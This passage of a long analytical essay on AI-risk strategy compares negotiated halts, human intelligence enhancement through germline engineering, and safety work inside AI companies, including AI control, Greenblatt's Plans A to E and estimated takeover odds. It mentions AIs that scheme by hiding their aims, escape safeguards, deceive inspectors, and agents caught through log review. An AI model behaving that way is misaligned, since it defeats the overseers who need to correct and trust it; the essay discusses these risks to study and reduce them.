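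The scenario also describes a shutdown, Plan S, in which nobody trains more capable AI until there is a strong consensus that it is safe. MIRI's treaty is a version of Plan S that could last decades. The scenario's preferred version lasts at least three to five years, after which development resumes more slowly than in Plan A. Supporters of both plans generally want superintelligence eventually.

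They disagree about how to use a deal that may not last. One of the scenario's authors puts the risk that an agreement collapses or becomes badly impaired within five years at 35–40%. If it broke down after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had help from increasingly capable AI during that time, while those under Plan S would have had weaker tools. The author also guesses that Plan A would last longer, since better AI could help invent better ways to verify compliance, but admits that progress might be destabilising instead.

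Supporters of Plan S reply that a simple rule is more durable. Everyone can understand "train nothing new", and inspectors can check it. Plan A requires officials to decide again and again whether a more powerful system is safe enough, for years and across dozens of companies, when one bad decision could be fatal. Supporters of Plan S also doubt that the extra help from AI would be worth much. They think an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust, and that weaker systems are mostly good at the parts that aren't slowing the research down.

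It is just as uncertain which plan governments would accept. Plan A gives up fewer of AI's benefits, so it should meet less resistance from business. But it requires a public that already distrusts AI to let it take over much of the economy. Advocates of a shutdown argue that governments able to carry out Plan A in full would be only two or three steps from Plan S. A defender of Plan A thought a shutdown was probably a little harder to achieve, but didn't think even that was obvious.

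The choice between the plans may matter less to someone deciding what to work on now than the argument suggests, because both plans need a way to track chips and an understanding between Washington and Beijing. One of the scenario's authors also told a reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better (AI Futures Project). The choice matters more to someone drafting the terms of a deal, and it depends largely on whether AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Karnofsky and MIRI disagree about much the same question.

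A contributor from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, has suggested a compromise called "Plan A*". Governments would restrict the supply of computing power but let algorithms improve, which the contributor thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This would also avoid the chip stockpile, the most sharply criticised part of Plan A.

### A broken deal and a faster race

The research organisation Forethought worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that superintelligence soon follows. Plan A postpones this while companies accumulate the chips that would speed it up. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with firewood.

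In the scenario, the world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the scenario's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 (5²) and about 600 times faster in 2040 (5⁴). A process that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also immediately start using all the published but forbidden algorithms.

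The scenario addresses this problem by making each side able to destroy the other's computers. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them a coded signal. A government that cheated would lose its data centres before it could benefit from cheating.

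Forethought doubts that this would work. A delay of even a few days in detecting the cheating or destroying the computers could be fatal, and the cheat would have prepared to obstruct both. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would also discourage the victim from acting. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. To prevent a quick recovery, it would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. One remedy Forethought suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval, but this will not reassure a pessimist who doubts that anyone can build such systems.

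This criticism is much weaker against MIRI's halt. The draft allows the council to limit chip production and bans research into faster chips and better algorithms, so a country that left after ten years would not have ten years of stored-up progress to exploit. It would still have its existing chips. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning these along with the factories, after which a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could go on using today's AI. Scrapping the chips could also help a cheat, as an *AI 2040* co-author pointed out to a reader. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, but might win outright if everyone else had scrapped theirs.

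Forethought leans towards freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly, partly because adding chips later is easier than destroying them. It remains sympathetic to Plan A and isn't sure which approach is safer.

The worse humanity's odds are without a deal, the less harm a failed deal can do. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make matters worse. Suppose a failed deal would halve humanity's chance of survival. A pessimist who puts that chance at 1% would expect to lose half a percentage point, while an optimist who puts it at 90% would expect to lose 45. A follower of MIRI can therefore reasonably discount the objection that a deal might fail and leave things worse, though the objection still matters to someone who thinks the odds are about even.

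### Ways the campaign itself could backfire

A campaign for a halt could do harm even if no halt follows. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or the effort to get one, might go wrong.

One risk is that the campaign draws attention to how powerful superintelligence would be, and governments respond by trying to get it first. Scher and colleagues think governments may start secret projects as they grasp what is at stake, and they see that as a reason to reach an agreement sooner. They also argue that nobody would win such a race, because the winner could not control what it had built. But a leader who believed only that superintelligence would be powerful would have good reason to speed up, so campaigners take a real risk whenever they talk about what it could do without explaining why nobody would control it.

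Another danger is that a pause comes too early. If nothing terrible happens, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. Hasty rules might also create a lot of paperwork without making anything safer. MIRI answers that nobody can tell in advance when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. Its staff also propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This addresses the worry about timing better than the worry about quality, because Congress could still pass a bad law after a frightening incident and then feel that it had dealt with AI.

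Bostrom also worries that the machinery needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring system they propose, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is persuasive only if someone is about to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. MIRI itself thinks this is unlikely, but people more hopeful about alignment have good reason to worry about it.

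Bostrom considers these dangers plausible but puts no probabilities on them. He also mentions possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research as a milder alternative to a pause. His list of dangers shows that seeking a halt could do net harm, but not that it probably would. It still gives campaigners good reason to be careful about what they ask for.

### What a delay would cost

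Even a halt that worked perfectly would delay any benefits of aligned superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks it could prevent most deaths by curing disease and ageing. His paper asks what would be best for people already alive, leaving future generations aside.

In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If the risk of that is x, launching it immediately gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%, so even a very high risk would be worth taking if the only alternative were never to build it.

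Waiting is usually better than either, because safety research can reduce the risk. Bostrom derives a formula for the best delay. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best delay is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. The formula gives these results:

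| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% | Best delay if it starts at 95% | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 31 years | 50% or 69% |
| 10% | 9 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 5 years | 3% |
| 90% | 2 years | 2 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense in this model only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn fastest once they have a real AGI to study, so he favours getting there quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. MIRI thinks that would be too late, because a system worth studying might already be able to escape.

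Pessimists like those at MIRI believe that the risk is very high and that research is reducing it slowly. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's own formula is 31 years, roughly the sort of halt that MIRI has in mind. But the formula then makes launching the best choice at a 69% risk of killing everyone, because the people taking the gamble would otherwise die of old age. Few advocates of a halt would accept that, because they also care about the generations who would never be born.

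## The case for enhancing human intelligence

If nobody solved alignment during a long halt, the halt would only postpone the danger. Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen doubt that people of today's ability would solve alignment even with decades to work on the problem, so they want to make some people much smarter.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell whether they knew how to turn lead into gold or merely thought they did. Scientists still tend to give up a favourite theory only after it has failed several times, but with superintelligence the first failure might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers who notice their own rationalising and hardly ever expect a bad idea to work. Einstein reached general relativity from very little evidence, and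 they think people one or two steps beyond him might do something similar for alignment.

Benson-Tilsen argues in the *FAQ* that alignment lacks insight rather than money, and compares the task to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon in fifteen years. If even enhanced people can't solve alignment, they might still help in other ways, for example by keeping a stricter ban in force or developing still better methods of enhancement. They might also cure the diseases that people hope AI will cure, which would weaken the case for taking the risk. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the book's website, adds that designing treaties and institutions is a hard intellectual problem too.

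Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have smarter humans than AI work on the alignment problem, because they think an AI capable of solving it would already be dangerous. Enhanced people would start with roughly the same emotions and motives as everyone else, and others could usually follow their reasoning. But enhanced people would still need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development halted first.

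How much enhancement would help depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment just needs more time and staff, ordinary researchers could solve it during a halt. If it is hard enough, even people slightly smarter than Einstein will fail. Enhancement makes the most difference to problems between these extremes, and nobody has shown that alignment is one of them. There is still a good case for having more first-rate minds, because solving problems that had defeated other scientists has often taken unusual ability.

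### Choosing or changing a child's genes

Benson-Tilsen favours germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children. It relies on polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Some companies already score embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) so that parents can choose one with a lower risk of disease. But a typical IVF cycle produces only about five embryos, according to *Superbabies putting the pieces together*, and probably none of them has the genes of a one-in-a-million genius.

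Raising intelligence further would require repeating embryo selection in a laboratory. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed this method, iterated embryo selection, in 2013. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos and select again, so that selection could run for several generations before anyone was born. This requires in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have done this in mice but not yet in humans, according to Beren Millidge's *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025).

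In *Meiosis is all you need*, Metacelsus proposes a shortcut that skips the embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a parent's chromosomes and passes half of them to each egg or sperm. Scientists would make stem cells go through meiosis, fuse the best of the resulting cells and repeat. Getting human stem cells through meiosis is difficult, and one laboratory tried several published methods and could not make them work.

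In chromosome selection, scientists choose the best available copy of each chromosome and assemble the full set in one cell. Benson-Tilsen described a crude version in *Chromosome selection* (2022). Two cells fuse into one with 92 chromosomes, the fused cell's descendants shed half at random, and scientists keep whichever descendant has the best 46. *High fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination* (Petris et al., 2025) describes a more precise technique, which replaced a chromosome in human cells with an engineered one and did little genetic damage. The technique doesn't yet assemble a whole genome, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that this kind of transfer will become fast and cheap enough to do so.

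Scientists could also edit the genome directly, using tools such as CRISPR to change many variants over several rounds. Editing is already a large industry, so the basic technique is proven, whereas most of the selection methods need steps that nobody has worked out. But it is harder to be sure that editing is safe, because it can create combinations that have never existed, while selection only rearranges long stretches of DNA that living people already carry.

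In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Benson-Tilsen concludes that the main obstacle is preparing a cell to become a baby, rather than giving it the right genes. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a stem cell with an ideal genome but the wrong marks will not grow into a healthy child. Simple embryo selection avoids this problem, and chromosome selection might largely avoid it if scientists could take intact chromosomes from sperm. Benson-Tilsen is not a biologist and warns that a "layman's optimism" affects his judgement of what is easy.

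Benson-Tilsen thinks that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists might have a strong enhancement method within five to ten years. The children would then need another 15 to 20 years to grow up. Millidge estimates 40 to 50 years, allowing 15 to 30 for the technology, at least 20 for the children to grow up and several more for them to do their work. Much of the difference arises because Millidge has in mind millions of enhanced people a year, which would require artificial wombs, while Benson-Tilsen could start with ordinary pregnancies. Whether even the shorter delay is short enough depends mostly on how long a halt lasts.

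### How much smarter the children might be

Some advocates aim for intelligence about seven standard deviations above average, and others imagine IQs of 300 or more. The average IQ is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, so the first goal is an IQ of about 205. If IQ followed a bell curve all the way up, one person in 780 billion would reach 205, and 780 billion is several times the number of people who have ever lived. Tests can't measure anything near that level because there are hardly any such people to compare against.

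The gain that germline engineering can offer depends on how well the polygenic score predicts intelligence. In the simplest model, the expected gain in IQ equals the gain in the score multiplied by the correlation between score and IQ, with both gains in standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen uses a correlation of 0.4:

| Standard deviations above average | IQ | Natural rarity | Gain in the score needed, at a correlation of 0.4 |
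|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 5 |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in a billion | 15 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 17.5 |

Under this model, simple embryo selection raises IQ very little. The standard deviation of scores among siblings is only about 70% of that among strangers, and the best of five embryos is on average 1.16 sibling standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain is therefore 0.4 × 0.71 × 1.16, or about a third of a standard deviation, which is about 5 IQ points. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the scores available then, and found that the gain rises very slowly with the number of embryos.

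Choosing each chromosome separately is much more powerful than choosing among embryos, because every embryo combines good chromosomes with bad ones. If scientists could take the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome, and all the chromosomes mattered equally, the score would rise by about 3.8 standard deviations, or 23 IQ points. With four copies to choose from each time, the gain would be about 42 points. Benson-Tilsen therefore seems right to call the method strong, provided that someone can make it work and the correlation really is 0.4.

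Independent evidence suggests a lower correlation. *Genome-Wide Association Meta-Analysis in 269,867 Individuals* (Savage et al., 2018) produced a score that explained at most about 5% of the variation in intelligence, a correlation of roughly 0.23. Later scores draw on more data, but Benson-Tilsen says he has not evaluated the research behind the figure of 0.4. Part of any such correlation comes from family background rather than the child's own genes, and changing the genes would not reproduce that part. If the causal correlation were 0.2, every gain calculated above would halve. The scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants.

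Advocates still expect large gains. One wrote in 2026 that germline engineering was very likely to add two standard deviations to intelligence in a single generation, and pretty likely to add between three and six. In *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* (April 2026), Benson-Tilsen argues that scientists already know enough genetic variants to reach at least six standard deviations above the mean. In the simple model, the effects of those variants add up to tens of standard deviations, so the variants could lose much of their effect in combination and still be enough. He acknowledges that nobody has tested this.

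The estimate of two standard deviations is plausible if the laboratory methods work. It requires raising the score by five standard deviations if his correlation is right, or by ten if the true correlation is half that. A gain of six would require raising the score by 15 or 30, far outside the range in which anyone has compared scores with actual people. Supporters note that breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. But breeders could check the results in each generation, and they accepted much ill health in the birds.

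Producing people seven standard deviations above the mean might not require raising the average that far, because much of the variation in intelligence has causes the genetic score doesn't capture. If germline engineering raised the average by five standard deviations and the score had a correlation of 0.4 with intelligence, about 1.5% of the children would exceed seven, or roughly 150 in ten thousand births. Because of the same variation, parents could shift the odds for a child but could not choose a particular result.

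### Risks to the children

Most of the strong methods require growing cells in a dish for months, and cells pick up at least one mutation each time they divide. According to Benson-Tilsen, a 20-year-old man's sperm might carry a couple of dozen new mutations and a 70-year-old's well over a hundred, while stem cells could pick up hundreds in several months. Some of these mutations could cause cancer, and the cells that carry them are sometimes the ones that grow best in a dish. Scientists could sequence the cells repeatedly and discard the damaged ones, but this would be slower and more expensive.

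Genetic variants that raise intelligence might also affect other traits. The known overlaps are mostly small and often favourable, since people with higher intelligence are slightly less likely to have many mental illnesses, though slightly more likely to be autistic. Benson-Tilsen expects common variants to be fairly safe and would also select for general health, but he accepts that a large change could affect some trait that researchers have not yet compared with intelligence. Animal tests could catch many physical defects, but it would take decades to learn how the first children turned out as adults.

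In *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), an international commission convened by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists can reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones. It recommended limiting first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. Raising intelligence by several standard deviations would require changing hundreds or thousands of variants in children who would probably be healthy anyway, so it is much harder to justify than any use the commission was prepared to consider.

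### Enhancing adults

An adult who became smarter could start work without the 20-year wait. In 2023, two advocates of genetic enhancement argued that editing genes in brain cells might make adults significantly smarter. One of them, who writes as kman, now calls that essay "very overly optimistic". In a 2026 discussion of *AI 2040*, kman wrote that the idea would need big breakthroughs in gene editing and in delivering the editing tools to the brain, and that a small project could not make progress on it. kman still wants a huge project to attempt it and is starting an organisation to map the possible methods, but considers germline engineering much easier and quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

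Brain-computer interfaces would connect the brain to electronics, perhaps giving people more working memory. One *AI 2040* author does not expect them to raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations, and said the scenario would probably have been different otherwise. Brain emulation would copy a person's brain into software, which could then run faster or improve itself. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation would work but would take longer than germline engineering and be very dangerous. Yudkowsky has suggested the more modest step of using brain scanners to teach people to notice when they are rationalising, though he called it a Hail Mary pass.

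Benson-Tilsen argues that adult methods are unlikely to be faster than germline methods unless someone spends on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Germline researchers can learn from the genes and abilities of people already alive. Researchers working on adults would have to try a treatment on a volunteer, wait perhaps a year to see whether it helped, and probably repeat this many times. Animal tests could show whether a treatment was safe but not whether it made humans smarter. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and the skull and blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach. A tenfold increase in an implant's electrodes may take several years, and a useful implant may need several such increases.

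He says he would probably join an adult project of that size if one existed. His argument is persuasive about large gains, since nobody has a clear method for achieving them in adults. It is less persuasive about a drug or training method that made researchers slightly better, because they could use it as soon as it worked. But a slight improvement might not be enough to solve the problem Yudkowsky wants enhanced people to work on.

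### Whether smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner

Very clever people already work at AI companies, and enhancement could supply more of them. Benson-Tilsen himself sets out the case against enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification). He thinks enhancement would most accelerate research that depends on difficult new ideas. That includes alignment, but also the search for new kinds of AI, which can be done on ordinary computers and would be hard to detect under MIRI's draft treaty. AI researchers can also try many ideas in parallel and quickly see which ones work. Alignment researchers get less feedback, and they may need wisdom and patience that a high IQ doesn't bring. Persuading politicians takes legwork and time, so extra intelligence would speed it up less.

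Enhancement could do harm even if it sped up AI and alignment research equally. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years of research away and alignment is 60. If enhanced people doubled the speed of both, dangerous AI would arrive in 10 years and alignment in 30, so the danger would come a decade sooner. Alignment would come first only if enhancement sped it up more than three times as much as AI research, or if a halt held AI research back.

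In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen replies that if making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, it would be a strange coincidence for the present level to be the safest. He adds that a richer and healthier society would have less reason to gamble on AI, and that cleverer AI researchers would more easily see that their work could kill them. He also argues that alignment may have to succeed on the first serious attempt, in which case careful thought would help more than trial and error.

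The question about making people less intelligent is a useful check on status quo bias, but it doesn't settle much. Society has had time to adapt to the present range of ability, and a sudden change might disrupt how it controls dangerous technology, as Benson-Tilsen himself points out. A reader observed that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none work on AI risk, even now. This is fairly good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make people see the danger or act on it. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking about the problem, and that it increased the importance of the culture in which enhanced children grow up. A lasting halt would remove much of the risk, so the objection is strongest against enhancing people while the AI race continues.

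### Whether enhanced people would share our values

Millidge argues that aligning enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI. People want power and status, and some lie skilfully to get it. Engineers can copy an AI, run experiments on it, inspect its internal activity and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, but they can't do this to a person. An experiment in raising a better person also takes about 20 years. Each enhanced person would be different, so success with one would not guarantee success with the next. If a tenth of them turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, Millidge sees no acceptable way to deal with them. Millidge also doesn't think human biology gives people special access to good values, since we learn most of our morals from our culture and AI models learn them from the texts that culture produces.

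*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies that a slightly modified human should have slightly modified values, while an AI is a new kind of mind. Enhanced people would grow up in families, join existing institutions and need the same food, air and laws as everyone else. They would also arrive slowly enough for governments to respond. A reader added that society could tolerate a few psychopaths among them because the other enhanced people could keep them in check, whereas one badly made AI could copy itself and overwhelm everyone.

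Millidge's criticism is mainly about a society that hands its future to tens of millions of people with IQs of perhaps 300. Yudkowsky and Soares want only a group of visibly kind, modestly enhanced people working in a well-designed institution. They admit that such a group might try to seize power, but consider this a more ordinary problem than controlling an alien mind. Much of Millidge's criticism doesn't apply to their proposal. It applies more to Benson-Tilsen's, because he thinks restricting enhancement to people of good character would be wrong, and probably impossible.

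The comparison between AI and enhanced humans also depends on how well the tools for inspecting AI work. Millidge thinks these tools make AI easier to align. A pessimist who expects a superintelligence to deceive its inspectors will put little trust in the tools, and will prefer enhanced humans because their faults are at least familiar.

### Ethics and law

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen made the case to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Some replied that enhancement was eugenics and that merely discussing it would drive people away from the movement. One argued that groups who consider others genetically inferior have repeatedly gone on to persecute them, and that a technology's inventors have little say in how governments use it. Enhancement could also widen inequality if only the rich could afford it.

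Benson-Tilsen opposes eugenic policies, including paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to have them. He wants parents to choose for themselves, almost anyone to be able to afford the technology, and a liberal democracy to develop it first. These would be real safeguards, but they depend on how other people behave decades from now. He worries more about selecting for personality than for intelligence, because a government might want obedient children.

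The law is a more immediate barrier. Most countries that have rules on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, born in 2018. Since 2015, the US Congress has used spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such pregnancies, though clinics may screen unedited embryos. Benson-Tilsen expects the legal obstacles to ease as scientists show that the methods are safe, since the same technology could prevent disease. He guesses that roughly 45% of the public would support using it to prevent disease and 30% to raise intelligence.

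He also wants to keep the hope of reducing AI risk out of parents' decisions, so that nobody pressures them to have a certain kind of child for humanity's sake. By the same principle, nobody should pressure the children to work on alignment, and they might prefer another career, such as music. An advocate of enhancement must therefore hope that enough of them choose alignment work and are good at it.

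## The case for working inside AI companies

A halt needs governments to agree, and enhanced children would need about twenty years to grow up. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may decide that neither approach will work in time. They could still try to make the companies' own work less dangerous, and employees have the best access to that work.

### Ten worried employees

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris imagines a company whose leaders talk about AI risk in general but don't take misalignment very seriously, especially scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims until it can act on them. About ten employees are truly worried. They have little political capital, and at most they can make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

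More careful companies hope to make a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to use. To Shlegeris, this means less than a 1% chance that the company's AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AIs try hard to defeat the safeguards. He thinks competition will probably prevent companies from being that careful. Even a reasonable company would cut corners when rushed, and an unreasonable one would cut many more. He plans for the unreasonable company because he thinks too much safety work assumes a responsible one with a comfortable lead.

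The ten would have the same options as a responsible company, on a much smaller scale. They could gather evidence that the AI is dangerous, which might persuade their colleagues to do more. They could add safeguards that make it harder for the AI to escape or cause other serious damage. They could also do alignment research to produce a model that people can trust to take over as much of the work as possible.

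Their safeguards would have to use little computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's total. The safeguards would also have to cause other teams almost no trouble, or the company would remove them. Anything complicated would have to stay within the team. These limits favour AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Redwood specialises in control, and Shlegeris says scenarios like this are an important reason to work on it.

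Shlegeris calls the scenario "scarily plausible" and thinks that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger from such a company, though he doesn't say by how much. He would like every major AI developer to have at least a few such people. He usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, but he thinks one more person adds much less at Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. Anthropic might still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

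This kind of research matters because far more worried people will be outside the careless company than inside it. Ten employees can't invent and test everything, so Shlegeris wants outsiders to prepare methods that the ten could adopt on a small budget. If the careless company is clearly ahead, its more responsible rivals might do more good by developing safety methods for it than by making their own AIs safer. If several companies are level, staff at the careless one should focus on preventing a disaster there and leave general research to people elsewhere.

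### Whether the ten could get anything done

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought Shlegeris was far too optimistic about what the company would allow. They disagreed first about compute. A frontier company might have around 1,000 researchers, so a team of ten would be 1% of them. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate argued that the team could get more than its share of compute because some of its projects, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models, would look sensible to almost anyone.

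Shah also started from 1%, but lowered his estimate because safety research usually needs less compute than making models more capable, and the company's leaders would think it less useful than their other researchers' work. He estimated 0.3%, or perhaps 1% if the ten were unusually well chosen. At 3%, each of them would have three times as much compute as the average researcher, and at 0.3% less than a third as much. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" team. That promise, which OpenAI didn't keep, was for a fifth of the compute it had at the time, spread over four years.

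Shah's figure seems more realistic for a company that doesn't care about the problem. But he thought a team could do useful work even with 0.3%, so compute wasn't his main objection. He said there were "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's workflow harder. The systems that run a company's products are complicated, and a safety team has to bother other people just to find out how those systems work. A commenter who agreed with Shah added that engineers tend to get something barely working and move on. Anyone who wants to change it later has to offer them a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

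Defenders of the scenario replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly deal with models the company uses internally. They accepted that some of the team would need more hustle and political savvy than safety researchers usually have. Shah saw no reason to assume that the ten would include such people. Even at Google DeepMind, which has its own safety team, Shah has asked how much time staff should spend building influence to get safeguards into products.

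He made one exception, for reviewing records of what the company's own AIs had been doing. The ten could probably do this, since it would slow few people down and the company might learn other things it wanted to know from the same analysis. The Hugging Face incident suggests that such reviews are quite valuable. A review of the logs might have caught OpenAI's agents sooner, though someone would also have needed the authority to stop them.

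Other commenters worried about how a company might respond to such a team. It could keep its departments so separate that the ten never learned what the riskiest projects were doing. It could stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it sees them as troublemakers. If AI did most of the work, a few trusted insiders might build superintelligence without telling the rest of the staff. A company could also prevent its employees from publishing evidence that its models were dangerous.

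Shlegeris has said that he used to think the problem needed a brilliant new insight, but that he could now list about forty measures, none especially hard, that would probably remove much of it. Over the same period, he became drastically more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to adopt. If he is right about the measures, someone who can get a few of them adopted may be more useful than someone who can invent another.

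### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt placed the ten-person team within a wider range of scenarios. He described five levels of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to give up to reduce the risk of a takeover, and what safety researchers could do at each.

| Plan | Who acts on the danger | Time gained for safety work | What they do |
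|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, under a strong agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Use the country's lead for a concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the company's lead on alignment, then quickly hand the work over to AI |
| D | A small team inside the company | Little or none | Use a little compute to reduce the risk and get research out of the AI |
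| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create more political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These figures describe whole situations rather than the effect of a small team. A company that tolerates ten people working on misalignment is probably more careful in other ways too, so adding ten people to a company that ignores the danger would not reduce the risk by the 30 percentage points that separate Plans D and E.

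The difference between Plans D and E also depends on how you define them. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, uses the same letters with some changes. Its Plan D requires AI projects to spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and anything less counts as Plan E. If Shah is right that ten people would get 0.3% of the compute, Shlegeris's company might be closer to Plan E than to Plan D.

Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the companies' staff and leaders especially important. He weighed each plan's likelihood against its risk. Research that helps only during a ten-year slowdown is wasted if nobody agrees to slow down, and under Plan E hardly anyone inside the company would use safety research. Under Plans C and D, a takeover is still a serious danger, but someone inside the company is trying to prevent it.

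*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that all five *AI 2040* authors who gave odds considered Plan D the most likely path. Greenblatt gave it a 28% chance, and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, gave it 50%. Their estimates for Plan A ranged from 3% to 15%. These odds support preparing for Plan D, but whether a new recruit should work on it rather than campaign for a halt also depends on how much the recruit could change in each case.

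Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A from 7% to about 19%. The original figure assumed that governments would carry out the plan almost ideally. His estimate for Plan D is still about 45%, so the gap has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 26. An agreement therefore looks less valuable than it did, though still much safer than a race.

Greenblatt is also more hopeful than his co-authors about what companies can do. Hamamoto reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 90%, twice Greenblatt's figure. For the scenario's version of Plan C, in which the leading company briefly pauses, Greenblatt says about 20%, one co-author says about a third, two say about half, and Kokotajlo and Larsen say roughly 70%. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan C is almost the same as his new one for Plan A, but the two come from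 different parts of the project and rest on different assumptions, so comparing them doesn't reliably show which plan he thinks is safer.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree widely about the danger, but both think Plan C is 20 to 25 percentage points safer than Plan D. Persuading a leading company to use its lead for safety work therefore looks worthwhile even on Kokotajlo's pessimistic estimates. But the company's leaders would have to make a real sacrifice, and ten employees with no political capital can't get them to do so by quietly adding safeguards.

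### How a company would use its lead

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Greenblatt and Larsen's draft advice for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. The company would keep improving its AIs until they could do both AI research and safety research by themselves, and then pause. Pausing earlier would be safer in one respect, but the AIs would be less help with safety work. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that waiting this long could carry a substantial risk of takeover if control methods stop working before then. They still think the overall risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some of that danger and saves its time for making the AIs trustworthy.

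During the pause, the company would use most of its lead to make these AIs more trustworthy and better at safety research. It would then hand over to the AIs, which would do nearly all the work of designing their successors and make the strategic decisions, because humans would be too slow to keep up. The company would need to save part of its lead so that the AIs didn't have to rush as well. The AIs would still have to stop less careful companies from building a dangerous superintelligence, for example by giving them a cheap alignment method, persuading governments to regulate them or staying ahead of them.

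Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a company follows the plan, which fits Larsen's estimate of 70% much better than Greenblatt's 20%. They also expect real companies to behave less sensibly. A company might keep racing when it should pause, then hand over control without deciding to, as its staff lose track of what the AIs are doing.

A team under Plan D couldn't order a pause. It might have to wait for the company to train more capable AIs and then use them to finish the most basic safety work in the time left. Hamamoto reports estimates that safety researchers would put in a total of about 200 years of work under Plan D, compared with a million under Plan A.

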